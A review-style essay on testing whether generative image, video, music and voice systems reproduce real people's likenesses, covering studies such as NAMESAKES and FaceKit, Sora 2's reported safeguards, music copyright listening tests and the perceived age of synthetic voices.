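Many studies of generated images test whether people can tell they are synthetic. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, had 165 people classify difficult pictures as real or AI-generated, and they were right 54% of the time. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, reached a similar conclusion about faces the viewers knew. Knowing someone's face may therefore do little to help people recognize a good synthetic image of that person.

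This question has a correct answer, but a likeness test needs a different question, as it does with voices. Everyone may recognize an actor in a crude cartoon that nobody would mistake for a photograph.

Work on likeness itself mostly relies on software. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four image models reproduce real people when a user types their names. It used the names of 1,269 public figures and, as controls, a slightly altered version of each, such as "Jolie Fuster" for "Jodie Foster". The models often produced a recognisable celebrity face for the real name and invented a plausible face for the altered one.

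The researchers wanted to detect memorised faces without needing a photograph of the person. They generated four pictures per name, converted each into a face embedding and measured how far the four spread out. For four pictures, their measure works out as

spread = ¾ × (1 − average cosine similarity between the pictures).

Four identical faces have a spread of 0, and four faces with an average similarity of zero have a spread of 0.75. Images of a memorised person tend to have a small spread, because the model keeps drawing the same face. The researchers also checked whether the average face for one name closely resembled the average face for any other, since a close resemblance suggests that the model is falling back on a generic face.

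Together, the two clues explained 33% to 58% of the variation in how closely the pictures matched a real photograph, depending on the model. They separated real names from altered ones fairly well, with an accuracy of 0.77 to 0.86 on the same scale as before, and higher for the more famous half of the list. A red team could use them to find names worth testing with human viewers. Varied pictures don't show that a name is safe, since four different pictures might all remind viewers of the same actor. About 74% of the people on the list are white, and the clues predicted similarity less well for women and for Black people.

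The altered names are also useful as a baseline, because they suggest much the same sex and background as the real ones. If 60% of viewers name Foster when shown pictures made with her name, and 5% name her when shown pictures made with the altered name, the difference is 55 percentage points. Testers could make the same comparison with voice systems that accept written descriptions.

*FaceKit* (2026) uses a different control. It trained an image generator on photographs of patients with rare diseases, then checked whether the generated faces revealed who the patients were. Children with the same syndrome can look alike, so some resemblance is coincidence. *FaceKit* therefore set each similarity cutoff by how often real photographs kept out of training would cross it. If 1% of those photographs cross the cutoff, about 47 of the 4,746 synthetic faces should cross it by coincidence, and 142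 would be a warning that some faces reveal real patients.

No excess appeared at any cutoff. This is good evidence that the generator doesn't usually copy patients, but it can't rule out a rare copy, because one reproduced face wouldn't stand out among the 47 coincidental matches. To find one, somebody would have to look at the closest matches individually.

Face software, like voice software, may identify people well without judging resemblance as people do. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six models that shared a design but differed in their training tasks and images. People's judgments resembled those of models trained either to work back from a picture to the face, pose and lighting that produced it, or to tell apart faces in natural photographs. A developer should check any face model against viewers'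 ratings before relying on it.

### What OpenAI reports about Sora

OpenAI named misuse of likeness as a new risk in its *Sora System Card*, which covered its first video generator. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes rules against generating public figures from text, and against showing other real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo. External red teamers tested likeness use, sexual content, violence and other categories.

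The card reports the results of thousands of adversarial prompts, but its table mentions likeness only under sexual content. In that category, the safeguards blocked 98.4% of the unsafe videos that used someone's likeness and 96.0% of those that didn't. Neither figure measures how often Sora 2 produced a recognisable person in an otherwise harmless video, and the card describes no test in which viewers said whom they saw.

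Events after the launch suggest that such a test would have helped. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* reports that celebrities at first had to opt out, which doesn't match the card, and that Altman switched to an opt-in rule after a wave of inappropriate videos. OpenAI later published a longer account of its safeguards, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* notes that the account gave no external evaluation data.

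OpenAI later let people upload photographs of friends and family if they attested that everyone pictured had consented, according to *Creating with Sora safely*. Neither this consent requirement nor a filter that blocks names can prevent an invented character from resembling a real person by accident.

Video also combines picture and sound, so testing them separately could miss a likeness. One proposal is to show one group of judges the silent video, play another only the sound, and give a third both. If 15% name an actor from the picture, 10% from the voice and 50% from the two together, neither separate test would have revealed the problem. Each group needs its own controls, and each judge should be in only one group.

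### Music

A generated song can copy a tune, a singer's voice or a style, and a developer who tests for one may learn little about the others. Most experiments concern tunes, because courts in copyright cases must decide whether two songs are "substantially similar". American courts rely partly on the impressions of ordinary listeners, an approach known as the "lay listener test".

Jamie Lund, a law professor, tested whether the performance affects those impressions. She took pairs of melodies from two real disputes and changed features such as tempo, key and orchestration, but not the melodies themselves. Listeners then judged the same pair of melodies very differently, according to *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (Yuan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023). A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell thought the study gave reason to doubt that juries can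 decide such cases. Two disputes are a small sample, but the result suggests that any test of copying should account for how the songs are performed, since two songs can seem alike because they share a drum sound.

Yuan and colleagues played excerpts from 40 decided music copyright cases to 28 people, and gave 23 others only the melody or only the lyrics. The courts had found infringement in 18 of the cases. People who heard the full recordings agreed with the court 58% of the time, barely above the 55% they would have got by always answering "no infringement", the answer they leaned towards. When the researchers averaged the answers for each case and chose the best cutoff, agreement rose to as much as 83%. Similarity ratings from 1 to 5 also predicted the decisions better than yes-or-no answers about infringement.

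The better of two algorithms lined up the notes of both melodies and calculated

100 × identical notes / average length of the two melodies.

If melodies of 20 and 24 notes share 11, the result is 50%. The algorithm agreed with the court in 30 cases (75%) with its best cutoff, 44.6%. The listeners agreed with the court in about 33 cases (83%), only about three more. Both results are better than they would be on new cases, because each cutoff was chosen on the same cases used to test it.

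The melody algorithm's scores correlated at 0.77 with the ratings of people who heard only the melodies, but at 0.41 with the ratings of people who heard the full recordings. An algorithm that compared the overall sound had almost no correlation with the ratings of full recordings (0.07). Musicians did about as well as other people, although there were only 11 of them.

Court decisions are a poor measure of how similar two songs sound to people. A defendant who had no access to the earlier song can win however similar the two are, as the Bee Gees did over "How Deep Is Your Love". Clear cases also tend to settle, so researchers are left with the hard ones. In the dispute over George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord", the judge considered it the same song as "He's So Fine" with different words, and more than half the notes matched. But Yuan and colleagues' listeners rated the recordings below 2 out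 of 5 for similarity. Their ratings may be wrong about copying, but they are the right evidence for what an audience would notice.

Recent work on generated music has better controls. In *How Close to the Theme?* (2026), 20 listeners used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how similar two generated pieces were to an original, without knowing which one the software had tried to make more similar. The researchers excluded unstable clips, because listeners might have rated them lower for poor quality rather than for lack of similarity, and rendered everything as solo piano. That removes Lund's problem, but a tester who wants to know whether a song sounds like a particular artist needs the voice and production, which solo piano removes.

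*The Artist is Present* (2025) describes songs that the AI music service Udio produced from requests that only described the music. The songs sound very close to Bon Iver, an American act known for its distinctive vocals. The paper treats the likeness as the most direct evidence that Udio trained on the artist's recordings. Udio may well have done so, but likeness alone can't prove it, for the same reason as in Greene's case. The paper's author also wrote the requests, looked for Bon Iver and judged the results. A stronger test would be to send Udio equally detailed descriptions of several other artists, mix up the songs and ask new listeners who is singing.

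*Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) found no standardised way to run listening tests on generated music. In common tests, listeners judge whether a piece could pass as human-made, which rewards imitation, according to the survey. A near-copy of a famous singer might score very well on such a test.

### The apparent age of a voice

Listeners can estimate a speaker's age, but not precisely. In *Can you hear my age?*, Skoog Waller, Eriksson and Sörqvist (2015) played recordings of 36 Swedish speakers to 81 students. The average error was 8.1 years for the youngest speakers, 9.2 for the middle-aged and 14.5 for the oldest. Listeners guessed too high for young speakers and too low for old ones, perhaps because a guess near the middle is safest when the voice gives few clues.

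*Vocal Age Disguise* found the same pattern for natural speech:

| True age | Average estimate, women | Average estimate, men |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 | 27 | 31 |
| 40–45 | 39 | 44 |
| 60–65 | 54 | 53 |

Real women in their early twenties therefore sounded older than they were, on average. This is some reassurance for a developer who records a young woman speaking normally, but some listeners may still think she is a minor. Suppose age estimates for a product voice average 24, with a standard deviation of 6 years. If they follow a bell curve, about 16% of listeners will think the speaker is under 18.

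Skoog Waller and colleagues found that playing read speech 10% faster made speakers sound younger, and that women generally sounded younger than men. A lively, quick female assistant voice combines both traits. *Perception of speaker age in children's voices* reports that adults who listened to speakers aged 5 to 18 judged boys' ages fairly accurately but underestimated girls' ages more as the girls got older, so some older teenage girls sound like younger children.

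In *Vocal Age Disguise*, speakers who deliberately tried to sound younger lowered the average estimate of their age by only about two to three years. But software can raise the pitch and imitate a smaller vocal tract at once, so a synthetic voice may sound much younger than the adult who recorded it. The experiments used ordinary human voices, so they can't show how often that happens.

A tester can check age estimates for human speakers against their birth dates, but a synthetic voice has no birth date. The actor's age can't replace it, since adults often voice children in cartoons, and a blend of a 25-year-old's voice and a 50-year-old's isn't either person's voice. The developer's design brief may specify a woman of 30, but that only records what the developer intended. If the harm comes from users hearing a child in, for example, a sexual conversation, the relevant result is the share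 of listeners who hear a child.

OpenAI's "child-coded voice" category for GPT-Live may cover apparent age, although the company hasn't defined it. Its Sora rules address apparent age more directly for images. They set stricter limits for "young-looking persons" as well as children, so an adult who looks 15 could trigger them.

A test for apparent age could work as follows. This is a proposal, not an established method.

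1. Judges hear the candidate voice mixed with real speakers aged 13 to 17 and 18 to 25, and with other synthetic voices designed to sound adult.
2. They estimate each speaker's age in years. Nobody mentions children, because "Does this sound like a child?" would suggest the answer.
3. The tester reports the share of estimates under 18 for each voice, not just the average.

Suppose 70% of listeners' age estimates for the real teenagers are under 18, compared with 4% for the real young adults and 15% for the candidate voice. The candidate sounds much more like an adult than a teenager, but listeners take it for a minor almost four times as often as they do a real young adult. If the product allows romantic conversation, the developer should choose an older-sounding voice.

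Voice clips should be long enough for listeners to judge the speaker's age. In *Comparing accuracy in voice-based assessments of biological speaker traits across speech types*, listeners estimated women's ages more accurately from a read passage than from vowels or single words. Older listeners also estimated higher ages for men, so a panel of students may not represent the public. But listeners don't need special familiarity with the voices, because nearly everyone knows what children sound like.

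### What transfers and what has to be measured again

Control items carry over to all three judgments, as long as they are difficult enough. *Perceptual vs. automated judgements of music copyright infringement* (Yuan et al., 2020), an earlier study of 17 music cases, included random pairs of songs that nobody had disputed. Listeners judged nearly all of these pairs correctly, compared with 50% to 60% of the disputed pairs. The controls showed that people were paying attention, but not how often they would hear copying in two ordinary songs of the same genre. Measuring that requires controls that match the candidate in genre, as control voices match in sex, age and accent.

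Graded answers carry over too, because a rating preserves differences that a yes-or-no answer discards. Using fresh judges also carries over, because when a team searches through 500 voices, faces or songs, the highest score is probably partly due to luck.

The number of judges has to be worked out again for each kind of output. Yuan and colleagues found much more variation between cases than between listeners, which suggests that adding songs may help more than adding people. If clips and judges vary independently, the standard error of an average rating is roughly

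√(variance between clips / number of clips + variance between judges / number of judges).

Suppose ratings on a 100-point scale vary between clips with a standard deviation of 20, and between judges with a standard deviation of 10. With 10 clips and 50 judges, the standard error of the mean rating is about 6.5 points. Doubling the number of judges lowers it only to 6.4, while doubling the number of clips lowers it to 4.7. A small pilot can estimate both standard deviations.

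Error rates don't carry over either. In Tang and Groh's study, 26% of answers wrongly matched two similar speakers, but that figure can't be used to estimate how often viewers confuse two actresses, or how often a woman of 25 sounds 17.

A developer can still set the limit for release by weighing the consequences of the two mistakes, but these differ widely between voices and pictures. Replacing a finished product voice might cost $100,000, whereas generating another picture costs a few cents. The developer can therefore afford to discard a picture if even a few viewers in a hundred would recognise someone in it, but the same limit might rule out many voice actors.
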